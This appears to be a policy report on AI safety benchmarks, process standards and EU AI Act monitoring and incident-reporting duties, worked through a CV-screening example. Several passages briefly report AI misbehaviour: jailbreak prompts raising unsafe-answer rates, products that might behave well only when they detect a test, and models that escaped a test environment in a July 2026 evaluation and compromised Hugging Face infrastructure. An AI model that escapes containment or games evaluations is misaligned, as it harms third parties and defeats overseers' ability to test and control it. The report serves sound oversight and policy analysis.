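MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the first English grades, for 15 systems from 2024. Four got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none got Excellent. Mistral Large got a Fair on its own and a Good with a filter on its output. The filter is part of the product, so a standard has to specify which combination of model and filter it covers. If a company passes with the filter and then sells the model without it, the result doesn't apply to the product it sells.

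The benchmark has grown since then. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 109 models and 59,624 test prompts for the benchmark family. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several frontier models were rated Good or Very Good in standard use.

The latest release uses version 1.4 of the safety benchmark. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that anyone can download. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain prompts and 18.65% of prompts that used known tricks for getting past safeguards. The 11.08% isn't comparable with a score on the full test, because they used only 264 plain prompts, chosen partly for how models had responded to them. They also found that automated judges still tend to mark safe answers as unsafe.

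Errors by the judges can matter more than the choice of prompts. Ghosh and colleagues found that these errors were the largest source of uncertainty they had observed, and that one system's margin of error spanned more than one grade as a result. The same judges score the reference models, so part of the error cancels out. Still, a pass-or-fail line between two grades would sometimes separate products that the test can't distinguish.

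A grade also goes out of date quickly. MLCommons rules require anyone who quotes a grade to name the language, the benchmark version, the system and the date they looked it up. This stops a company from using last year's grade to advertise this year's model, but doesn't make it retest. A short retest may not help much either. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts, a test with 12,000 prompts has a sampling margin of about ±0.25 percentage points. With 500 prompts the margin is about ±1.2 points, wide enough in the example above to stretch from Very Good to Fair. A test that short can detect a safeguard that has stopped working, but it will miss a slow decline.

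Taking part in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* is voluntary. The French edition lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that met the criteria for inclusion but have no grade because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. Makers of unsafe products have the most reason to avoid a grade, although the list doesn't give these companies' reasons.

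In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced a programme that would offer official testing and a risk label for non-specialists. It argued that the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 lacks the measurements needed to show that a particular model stays within acceptable risk. This fairly describes the gap between a process standard and a product standard, though MLCommons has an interest in filling that gap with its own tests.

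Its model for this is the crash-test rating for new cars. MLCommons reports that five-star cars went from almost none to more than 86% of one large market over several decades. But a safe car mainly protects its buyer, so the comparison fits harms to a chatbot's user, such as encouragement to self-harm, better than harms to other people, such as defamation.

### When context decides the risk

A test result doesn't show how much harm a product will do, because that also depends on how people use it. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a program that predicts machine failures. The risk comes mostly from how operators interpret the predictions, whether false alarms lead them to ignore the program, and how the maintenance schedule changes. An error rate that is fine for sorting social media posts could be unacceptable in a tool that helps diagnose disease.

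Even within medicine, the same accuracy score can mean different things depending on how common the disease is. Suppose a program detects 90% of the people who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 180 sick people and 80 healthy ones, so 69% of the people it flags are ill. In a screening programme where 10 of 1,000 people are ill, it flags 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones, so only 8% of the people it flags are ill. A standard that required only 90% accuracy would pass the program for both uses.

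Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers of standards. A horizontal standard covers AI in every sector and defines the methods, such as how to test a program on unfamiliar data or check whether its stated confidence matches its results. A sector profile sets the thresholds for one kind of use. A profile for medical triage could require a minimum detection rate at a stated frequency of disease, and confidence estimates that are accurate for each demographic group. A profile for railways could use the same tests with different limits. Laboratories could reuse their tools and expertise across sectors, and standards writers would not have to set a single error rate for the whole economy.

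This answers the objection well, but it would be slow. Pouget and Zuhdi estimate that a standard takes about three years to write and often more than five to update. The profiles would also have to wait for the unfinished European standards on accuracy and robustness. MLCommons suggests that bodies such as ISO set the objectives and benchmark organisations supply the measurements, which they can revise more quickly. The measurements would then keep up with the technology better, but a company could fall out of compliance because of a revision that no standards committee had voted on.

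Thresholds are harder to set for rights. Committees can base limits for medical software on existing medical practice, but they often have no equivalent for privacy or discrimination. Pouget and Zuhdi found that CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set such limits because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority.

### Systems with no fixed use

Sector profiles depend on knowing what the product is for. The maker of a CV-sorting program knows this, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to rank job applicants. Conventional risk standards start from a product's intended use and the misuse its maker can reasonably foresee, and for such a chatbot a list of either could be almost endless.

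Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how the knowledge that a test needs is split among the developer, the company that adapts the model and the final user. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how people will use it. The company that adapts the model knows more about its use but often has less technical skill. The final user understands the situation best but may know nothing about the faults the others have found. Some risks also arise only when parts from several companies are combined, so no single company could have found them by testing its own part.

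One reply is to test twice. The developer can test the model for hazards that matter in almost any use, such as help with weapons, and the company that gives it a definite job can then test the finished system for that job. An employer that uses a chatbot to rank CVs, for example, can calculate an impact ratio from its selection rates, as with any other hiring program. AILuminate partly allows for this approach by treating sexual content and specialised advice as hazards only in certain contexts. A company can leave out the sexual-content test for an adult service and keep it for a children's homework helper.

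The company that has to run the second test is often the one least able to do it. A small firm can't write thousands of prompts, and it may not be able to fix a fault in someone else's model. Pouget and Zuhdi recommend that standards require developers to pass on information about training data, possible biases and performance limits. This information would help the firm decide what to test, but the firm would still have to do the testing.

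AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make the problem worse. An agent chooses its own steps and may use other programs that the tester has never seen. Its behaviour can also change as it accumulates interactions, so an agent that passed a laboratory test may behave differently after six months of use.

### Tests and real use

Even a chatbot with a fixed purpose may behave differently outside the test. AILuminate's prompts come from contractors, because recording what vulnerable or malicious people actually type would invade their privacy. Each test consists of one prompt and one answer, so it can't identify a chatbot that responds sensibly at first but gives in after an hour of pleading. A product could also behave well only when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

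Longer simulated conversations deal with part of this. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 multi-turn conversations and scored them on 809 measures of good and bad behaviour. The models avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of evaluations overall and 16.3% of those on learning and skill development, the lowest of any area. A standard could use this kind of score to test for behaviour linked to the dependence on chatbots described in the previous section. But the benchmark records only what the chatbot did in a simulated conversation, not whether real users lost skills.

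The study also shows how much a ranking can depend on its designers' choices. The order of the models changed with the weight given to each measure and the age of the imagined user. Experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which is respectable for research but leaves many results open to dispute if a product's access to the market depends on the score.

Secret prompts make it harder to prepare for the questions, and running the tests under varied conditions, as Bisconti and Galisai propose, makes a result less dependent on one artificial setup. Even with both measures, passing doesn't prove that a product is safe. MLCommons states that its tests have "only negative predictive power", so a bad result reveals a problem, while a good one means only that the testers didn't find a critical weakness. Such tests can still justify keeping the worst products off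 the market, but evidence that the remaining products are safe has to come from what happens after release.

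## What does a process standard require, and does it reduce harm?

Process standards usually list the questions an organisation should answer and leave the answers to it. The four that matter most for AI overlap a good deal.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its AI work. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can adopt the standard and pay an outside body to certify its compliance. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments and has no requirements to certify against. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, groups its advice under the functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. EN 18286 is the European quality management standard for AI.

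ISO 9001's definition of quality includes meeting customers' expectations. The draft of EN 18286 published as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) instead defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Its definition of harm covers societal and economic harm, and its definition of an "affected person" includes people whom a system affects only indirectly. A rejected job applicant therefore counts as an affected person, even if the employer that bought the software is satisfied with it.

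*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) compares the two certifiable standards. ISO/IEC 42001 covers whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly, using controls it selects from a list. EN 18286 covers whether each AI system complies with the AI Act throughout its life, so the provider needs evidence for every system. The presenters work for BSI, which sells certification and gains if companies decide they need both, but the difference is real because a well-governed company can still have a bad product.

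### A CV-screening tool, step by step

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and recommends applicants for interview. These are the main provisions for each step, with clause numbers for EN 18286 from the October 2025 draft, some of which changed before publication:

| Step | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EN 18286 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 4.3 | Map 1.1 | 4.3, 8.3.1 |
| Affected groups | 4.2, A.5.4 | Map 1.1 | 8.3.1, Annex A |
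| Impact assessment | 6.1.4, 8.4, A.5 | Map 5.1 | 8.1 |
| Risk treatment | 6.1.3, 8.3 | Manage 1.3 | 8.1, 8.3.2 |
| Release decision | A.6.2.5 | Manage 1.1 | 8.4 |
| Monitoring | 9.1, A.6.2.6 | Measure 3.2, Manage 4 | 9.4 |
| Corrective action | 10.2 | Manage 2.3, 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Management review | 9.3 | Govern 1.5 | 10.2 |

The company starts by writing down what the tool is for, for example ranking applicants for warehouse and office jobs, with a recruiter making the final decision. It also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting the bottom half of the list without opening their CVs. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets the boundaries of its own management system, so its certificate might cover one division but not the one that makes the CV tool. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the European draft, defines the scope as a specific set of AI systems, which makes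 such a gap easier to spot.

Next, the company works out whom the tool could harm. It can conform to the draft without consulting those people. One example calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing a recruitment tool, but the clause it illustrates says only that the provider "should consider" consultation. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and examples aren't binding. A non-binding annex recommends starting consultation before design begins and turning to human rights organisations or other independent experts if the company can't reach the affected people directly.

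ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to document the possible consequences for individuals, groups and society in an impact assessment, and to consider them in its risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to do the impact assessment, including when to repeat it, who should approve it, and how to record harms from failures and misuse. The NIST framework calls for an estimate of each impact's likelihood and size, based on evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports.

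Suppose the company learns that a rival's tool marked people down for career breaks. The company's customers handle 20,000 applications a year, and 8% of the applicants, or 1,600 people, have had such a break. If its own tool wrongly screens out one in ten of them, 160 people a year lose the chance of an interview. Under the draft, the severity of this harm depends on how many people it affects, whether anyone can undo it, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk. The draft sensibly doesn't require a numerical score, since there is no agreed way to compare 160 lost chances of an interview with one leaked medical record.

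The company then decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk, the four options listed in the NIST framework. Transferring the risk is a poor choice for an externality. A contract that makes employers liable for discrimination protects the software company's finances, but it doesn't help the 160 applicants unless the employers then do something about the tool.

Suppose the company chooses to mitigate the risk by hiding employment dates from the model. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it compares its measures with a list of controls in Annex A and writes a "statement of applicability" explaining why it included or left out each control. Under the European draft, it must also turn the measure into a requirement that someone can verify, such as "Adding a two-year break to an otherwise identical CV changes its score by at most 2%", rather than just "The tool treats career breaks fairly".

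The draft requires a test plan before release, with numerical limits or other suitable criteria for accepting the results. Suppose the plan sets a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 between women and men for each type of job, and the tool scores 0.91 for office jobs and 0.72 for warehouse jobs. The company can either fix the tool or remove warehouse jobs from its intended purpose and sell it only for office jobs.

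*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers set limits on unacceptable risk and check them at every major decision about whether to proceed. The profile is meant for makers of large general-purpose models, but this advice also suits a CV tool, because a company that has already spent its budget will find it easy to decide that 0.72 is good enough. However, the company chose the 0.8 limit itself, and the same tool would have passed if it had written 0.7 in the plan.

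After release, the company must monitor the tool until nobody uses it. The AI Act also imposes monitoring duties, and the draft describes how a company might organise the work. The company chooses indicators, collects feedback from inside and outside the company, including from affected people, and defines in advance what counts as a breach. A breach could be a single event, a number of events within a set period, or a gradual drift. A company that defined only single events could miss an impact ratio that falls by 0.01 a month.

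Employers hold much of the data, since they know whom they interviewed and hired. If the company can't monitor the tool without employers' help, the draft requires it to put monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where needed to mitigate risk. Feedback from applicants is harder to get because they may not know that software read their CV.

Suppose the ratio for office jobs falls to 0.75 after an update. The company goes back to the old version, which solves the immediate problem. The draft also requires the company to find the cause, decide whether it needs to be removed, look for similar faults elsewhere, and check later that any fix worked. The cause might be a procedure that let small updates skip the fairness test. If the company's other products use the same procedure, they may have the same fault.

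The draft lists the parties that the company must inform about such a failure where applicable, including authorities, distributors and deployers, but not the applicants. The company must also "deal with the consequences" where applicable, which could mean asking employers to reread the rejected CVs, but the draft doesn't say so. This is a serious omission because the applicants are among the people the standard is meant to protect.

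Finally, senior managers review the whole system at planned intervals. The draft recommends that they look at complaints, audits, monitoring results and earlier corrective actions, and requires a record of the changes they decide on, including changes to resources. This step matters because only management can add staff if, for example, two people are handling complaints about 300 employers.

### Tracking well-being with IEEE 7010

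Even a company that did all this well might not find out what happened to the people its tool rejected. IEEE 7010, a 2020 standard, deals with this more directly. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, describe it as the first international standard for assessing AI's effects on well-being. They belonged to the group that wrote the standard, so their account is sympathetic.

The standard divides an assessment into five activities. The maker analyses who might be affected and talks to them, chooses well-being indicators, collects data, uses the results to improve the system, and repeats the process. The indicators come from twelve domains, including health, work, community, education and life satisfaction. The maker should draw them from established surveys where possible and record the source of each one, the reason for choosing it and any changes to it. Indicators often need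 changes because many describe whole countries, while a product may affect a few thousand people.

The most useful part is the plan for collecting data. The maker measures the indicators before and after people encounter the system, both for those people and for a statistically similar group that doesn't encounter it. For the CV tool, the maker could survey job seekers whose applications go through the tool and similar job seekers whose applications go only to human recruiters.

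Suppose average life satisfaction falls over six months from 6.5 to 6.0 on a ten-point scale in the first group, and from 6.4 to 6.2 in the second. Looking for work is unpleasant, so we would expect some decline even without the tool. The first group's score fell by 0.5 and the second's by 0.2, so the estimated effect of the tool is a loss of 0.3 points. This estimate is correct only if both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If the employers that use the tool are also in industries that are cutting jobs, some of the 0.3-point loss is due to those cuts.

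Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that linking a change in well-being to one product is difficult, but argue that this is a reason to improve the assessments rather than abandon them. That is reasonable for a large product with a big survey budget. A small vendor would struggle to find a comparison group, and asking rejected applicants about their mental health creates its own privacy risk.

IEEE 7010 is also a "recommended practice", which is less strict than a full IEEE standard, and it largely lets the maker decide how to respond to a bad result. Schiff and colleagues had no examples of its use to report in 2020 because it was brand new.

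### The case for regulating management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the standard explanation for why a government would require firms to plan instead of regulating the harm itself. It divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and producing outputs, and a regulator can intervene at any of these stages. The regulator can require a particular technology, such as a chimney filter, which works well if firms are much alike, or limit an output, such as grams of pollutant, which works well if someone can measure it. If firms differ a lot and outputs are hard to measure, the remaining option is to make firms plan.

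In food safety, for example, inspectors can't test every sausage for bacteria, and a rule written for a sausage factory won't suit a cannery. Under a system called HACCP, each plant has to work out where contamination could get in, set limits at those points, and keep records to show that it stays within them. The plant does the analysis because its staff know the production line better than any inspector does.

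AI often fits this description. A vendor knows what its model was trained on and what last week's update changed, and a regulator usually doesn't. But some AI harms can be measured well enough to set a limit on outputs. For example, a regulator could limit the impact ratio of a CV-screening tool, and it would lose that option if it relied entirely on planning. The argument for planning is stronger for harms such as growing dependence on chatbots, where nobody can yet defend a numerical limit.

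Coglianese and Lazer recognise that a firm may know how to reduce a harm and still not want to. A planning duty might lead a firm to discover the safeguard that cost 3 and spared outsiders harm worth 5, but the firm would still be 3 worse off for installing it. Without further pressure, planning changes a firm's behaviour only when it reveals a change that also benefits the firm. For example, a factory may find that it has been venting solvent it paid for, or a vendor may find that its tool has been rejecting good candidates, which its customers would also like to stop. Where the firm's interests differ from the public's, someone has to check that the firm acts on its plan.

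### Pollution-prevention planning

The best evidence that mandatory planning can reduce harm comes from US pollution laws. During the 1990s, fourteen states required manufacturing plants to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. In Massachusetts, for example, a plant had to write a plan and have a qualified planner certify it, but it did not have to carry the plan out.

In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear used data on about 31,000 plants across the country to compare changes in toxic chemical releases at plants that were subject to these planning laws and plants that weren't. Plants under the laws cut their releases by roughly 30% more and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law.

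That is a large effect for a law that may require only a plan. It may not have lasted because plants made the cheap improvements first and had fewer left to make under later plans. If so, a planning duty would need to be combined with another measure once the savings ran out, such as a limit that gets stricter over time.

The study has a major advantage over studies of voluntary standards because the plants didn't choose to be covered. But states chose whether to pass planning laws, and those that did may also have offered more technical help or enforced other pollution rules more strictly. It's hard to separate those effects completely from the effect of the planning law.

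The data were also incomplete, because plants reported their releases to the federal Toxics Release Inventory only if they used more than a certain amount of a chemical. A plant whose use fell just below the threshold could stop reporting while still polluting. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. That figure covers the overall decline in one state, so it can't simply be subtracted from the 30%, but it is a reason to treat the 30% with caution. Pounds released are also an imperfect measure of harm, since some chemicals are far more toxic than others.

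### ISO 14001 and the volunteer problem

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is voluntary like ISO/IEC 42001, and it sets no emission limits. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied its effects at US plants in two papers from 2005. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* covered about 3,700 facilities and found that certification improved their compliance with government regulations. *Covenants with Weak Swords* covered more than 3,000 large sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones did. Outside auditors check each certified facility, but the results don't have to be made public, which is why the second title calls the standard's enforcement weak.

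Comparing certified plants with uncertified ones can overstate the effect of certification, because better firms may be more likely to volunteer. Suppose careful plants cut their emissions by 10% a year and careless plants by 4%, with or without a certificate. If only the careful plants get certified, certified plants will improve by 6 percentage points more each year even though the certificate has no effect.

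Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's past emissions and compliance record, and modelled the decision to get certified along with its effects. This accounts for plants that were already careful, but works less well when a plant has just hired a manager who cares more about the environment and who both applies for the certificate and cuts emissions. Models of this kind depend on assumptions about why firms join, which the data can't fully test. The results are good evidence that ISO 14001 helped, but weaker than Bennear's evidence on mandatory planning.

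Some voluntary programmes did worse. The US chemical industry set up Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members improved more slowly than other chemical firms. Members did not need outside certification at the time, which may be why the programme attracted firms that wanted the reputation without doing the work.

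A study of ISO/IEC 42001 would face the same volunteer problem, because the first companies to get certified probably include many that already managed AI well or had corporate customers who demanded certification. To separate the effect of the standard from these differences, a researcher would need the same measure of harm from certified and uncertified companies, before and after certification. Bennear could use a public register that covered both plants subject to planning laws and plants that were not. For CV tools, the equivalent would be a register of every vendor's impact ratios, broken down by type of job.

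It is too early for any such result on EN 18286, because the AI Act's high-risk rules don't yet apply to hiring tools. The pollution studies make it plausible that these standards will reduce some harm, but we can't use them to predict how much. A factory manager can see a leaking valve and save money by fixing it, but a model's maker may not see that the model treats some applicants unfairly, and the unfairness may cost the maker nothing.

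### The paperwork objection

A company can produce the documents a process standard requires without changing anything else. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Olivier Boiral, 2007), a study of certified organisations in Canada, found that much of their environmental management was ceremonial, with documents that had little to do with daily work.

This could easily happen with AI. The CV company could set its minimum impact ratio at 0.6, hold a review meeting every year, and keep full minutes. Naderi and colleagues, who sell certification, warn that if companies with no high-risk systems use EN 18286 without clearly stating what they are measuring themselves against, the "quality" that a certificate attests "collapses toward an empty statement". They estimate that about 16% of the clauses lose their content for such companies, including those on monitoring after release.

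The usual reply is that process duties create evidence that other people can check. If the CV company's test plan set a minimum of 0.8, its test report recorded 0.72, and the company sold the tool for warehouse jobs anyway, the documents would prove it. Without them, an investigator would have to reconstruct the test, possibly on a model the company has since replaced. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires providers to link each version of a system to its documentation and to record every business they supplied it to, so a regulator could find out which employers used the faulty version.

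This is a good reply, but somebody has to read the documents. The draft requires the company to write them for auditors and keep them available to the authorities and to notified bodies, the outside assessors that governments designate. It doesn't require the company to publish them, so an applicant or a journalist may never see the 0.72 figure. The reply therefore depends heavily on auditors having a reason to examine the documents closely.

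Keeping records can also discourage a company from looking for problems. If a company tests for age bias and finds some, it creates evidence against itself that it could have avoided by not testing. Letting companies choose their own indicators makes this worse. A standard can reduce the temptation by specifying measurements that every company must make, so that skipping a test is itself a violation.

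Someone outside the company could also set the limits. The natural place for them is the European standards on bias and accuracy, which the draft of EN 18286 refers to. An assessor could compare the CV company's 0.6 with any numerical limits in those standards, but if they too leave the numbers to providers, the assessor can confirm only that the company met its own target.

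## What must be monitored and reported after release, and what is missed?

How a CV-screening tool treats real applicants at three hundred employers becomes clear only in use, and only if someone collects the data. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, held three workshops with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers to find out how organisations monitor AI systems after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort what they found into six categories. The last column here applies each category to the CV tool:

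| Category | Question | Example for a CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does it still rank qualified people above unqualified ones? |
| Operational | Does the service run reliably? | Does it process every CV on time? |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | Do recruiters open the CVs it ranks low? |
| Security | Is the system open to attack or misuse? | Can an applicant raise their score with hidden text? |
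| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and standards? | Does it meet the rules on discrimination? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do the same people get rejected everywhere? |

An employer has much more reason to pay for the first two kinds of monitoring than for the sixth, because a tool that breaks down costs it money. One workshop participant pointed out that customers have no incentive to pay extra for monitoring they don't want. The same problem affects any safeguard that protects only outsiders.

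Most societal harm belongs in the sixth category, which has no agreed metrics. Participants were still asking how to define an impact and how to tell whether some groups suffer more than others. Rao and colleagues also deliberately leave out society-wide indicators and economic trends, covering only the AI system and whatever interacts with it directly. This scope suits a guide to monitoring products, but it leaves a gap between what a company measures on its own system and what a statistics office measures for a whole country. Both could easily miss a gradual loss of writing skills.

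Participants also disagreed about who should do the monitoring. When anyone can download a model, there may be nobody who can monitor it, since the developer can't see how people use their copies and can't take them back. For systems that stay under a company's control, European and Californian law now assigns some of the monitoring.

### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The data can come from deployers or other sources. The provider has to use them to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. It also has to write a post-market monitoring plan that describes how it will do this.

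These requirements apply to one system at a time. A vendor's models could each comply and still keep rejecting the same people across many employers, as in the pymetrics data, and Article 72 wouldn't clearly require the vendor to check for this. The article's closest provision requires analysing, where relevant, how the system interacts with other AI systems.

The Act originally required the Commission to write a binding template for the plan. The 2026 amendment replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. In the preamble, the European Union says this is partly to let each provider fit its monitoring to its own organisation. That will save some companies pointless work but will make their results harder to compare. If one CV vendor tracks impact ratios by type of job and another tracks complaints per employer, an authority that holds both plans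 still can't tell which tool treats applicants worse.

### Serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they happened. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

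The third outcome is unusual for a law modelled on product safety because it does not require physical injury. A hiring tool that unlawfully discriminates can legally cause a serious incident, just as a surgical robot that injures a patient can.

The deadlines run from two to 15 days, as the law firm Jones Walker notes, and depend on what happened:

| What happened | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
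| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. A discriminatory CV tool sold across Europe might therefore come under the two-day deadline. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. *Article 73* then gives the authority seven days to take appropriate measures.

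These deadlines start only when the provider is aware of the incident and has established at least a reasonable likelihood that its system was involved. Somebody will usually notice a death, but to identify discrimination the provider has to calculate the figures, find the gap, and conclude that its product has led to a breach of the law. An impact ratio of 0.75 isn't automatically a breach in the EU, because an employer can sometimes justify a difference between groups. The reporting duty therefore depends on the provider's monitoring, since a provider that never calculates the ratio may never become aware of an incident.

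Gradual change is also hard to report as an incident. Suppose the tool's ratio starts at 0.91 and falls by 0.01 a month. After a year it is 0.79, but no incident happened on any particular day. The definition also covers only harm that has occurred, so a provider that catches a dangerous fault before it causes harm need not report it, although other companies might have learned from it.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of systems on the Annex III list to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives the example of finance, where banks already report major IT failures under a separate regulation. A bank would make an additional report under the AI Act if its system approved loans in a discriminatory way.

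The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on all this by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft and a reporting form that September, and the Commission took comments until 7 November. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft after the 2026 amendment.

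The amendment also changed who receives some reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it usually reports to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, which passes the information to the national authority. The same applies to high-risk systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

### What the deployer has to do

Since the deployer holds much of the data, the Act gives it duties too. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the authority.

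Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a sudden failure, but may be too short for a slow one. In the example above, an employer that deletes its logs after six months will have lost the evidence from the first half of the decline by the time the ratio reaches 0.79.

An employer will have to tell applicants when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This partly solves the problem, described in the previous section, that applicants couldn't complain about software they didn't know existed. But an applicant still can't tell from one rejection whether the software was unfair.

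Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, and update the assessment if relevant circumstances change. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It doesn't cover an ordinary private employer that uses a CV tool, although hiring is a high-risk use. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Covered deployers will have to use the final version and send the results to the authority.

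### When the duties begin

The 2026 amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems but not Articles 72 and 73, which are in another chapter. Those articles have therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists them as applicable from that day to providers of high-risk AI in regulated products.

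But the two articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest. The more natural reading is that the monitoring and reporting duties apply to no systems before then. The date for the guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the first high-risk rules apply, also fits this reading. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, an authority would find it hard to act against a provider that waited to comply.

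Deployers' duties are in the postponed part of the Act, so they start when the high-risk rules do. For AI in industrial machinery, the Commission must add corresponding monitoring and reporting duties to the machinery rules by August 2028.

Older systems get a longer exemption. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that first sells a CV tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to new employers for years without a monitoring plan, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 needs a plan from the first day. This gives the first vendor a reason to call its updates minor, and perhaps to delay a redesign that would make the tool fairer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change.

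### General-purpose models

Article 55 already imposes a separate duty on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has clarified that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

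The voluntary code of practice for these models details how companies can meet the legal duty, and those that don't sign it must meet that duty another way. Its Commitment 9 covers incident reports, and the Commission published a form for them on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). The deadlines are much like those for high-risk systems, with an extra five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model.

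The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 requires a company to assign four responsibilities internally: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. This answers part of the workshop participants' question about who should monitor, but it doesn't specify which societal harms to measure. The code names four risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation is likely to build up gradually across many users.

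The system had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

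In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The incident reports it had already received were probably incomplete, since it had to ask how many incidents there had been.

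### Yearly assessments under the Digital Services Act

The main duty in the EU's Digital Services Act is a yearly risk assessment, required even if no incident has occurred. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harmful effects on fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public health, children, and users' mental well-being. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on these risks.

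A platform must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. It must publish the assessment and the audit report, though it can remove confidential details. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and a detailed procedure for these requests has applied since 29 October 2025.

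This is the best-designed of the European duties for gradual harm. A researcher with access to a platform's data could compare what millions of users saw in January with what they saw in December, without having to identify a particular victim. But the platform writes the first assessment and chooses most of the indicators, so it can describe a risk at length without quantifying it. Access can also be slow or contested. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

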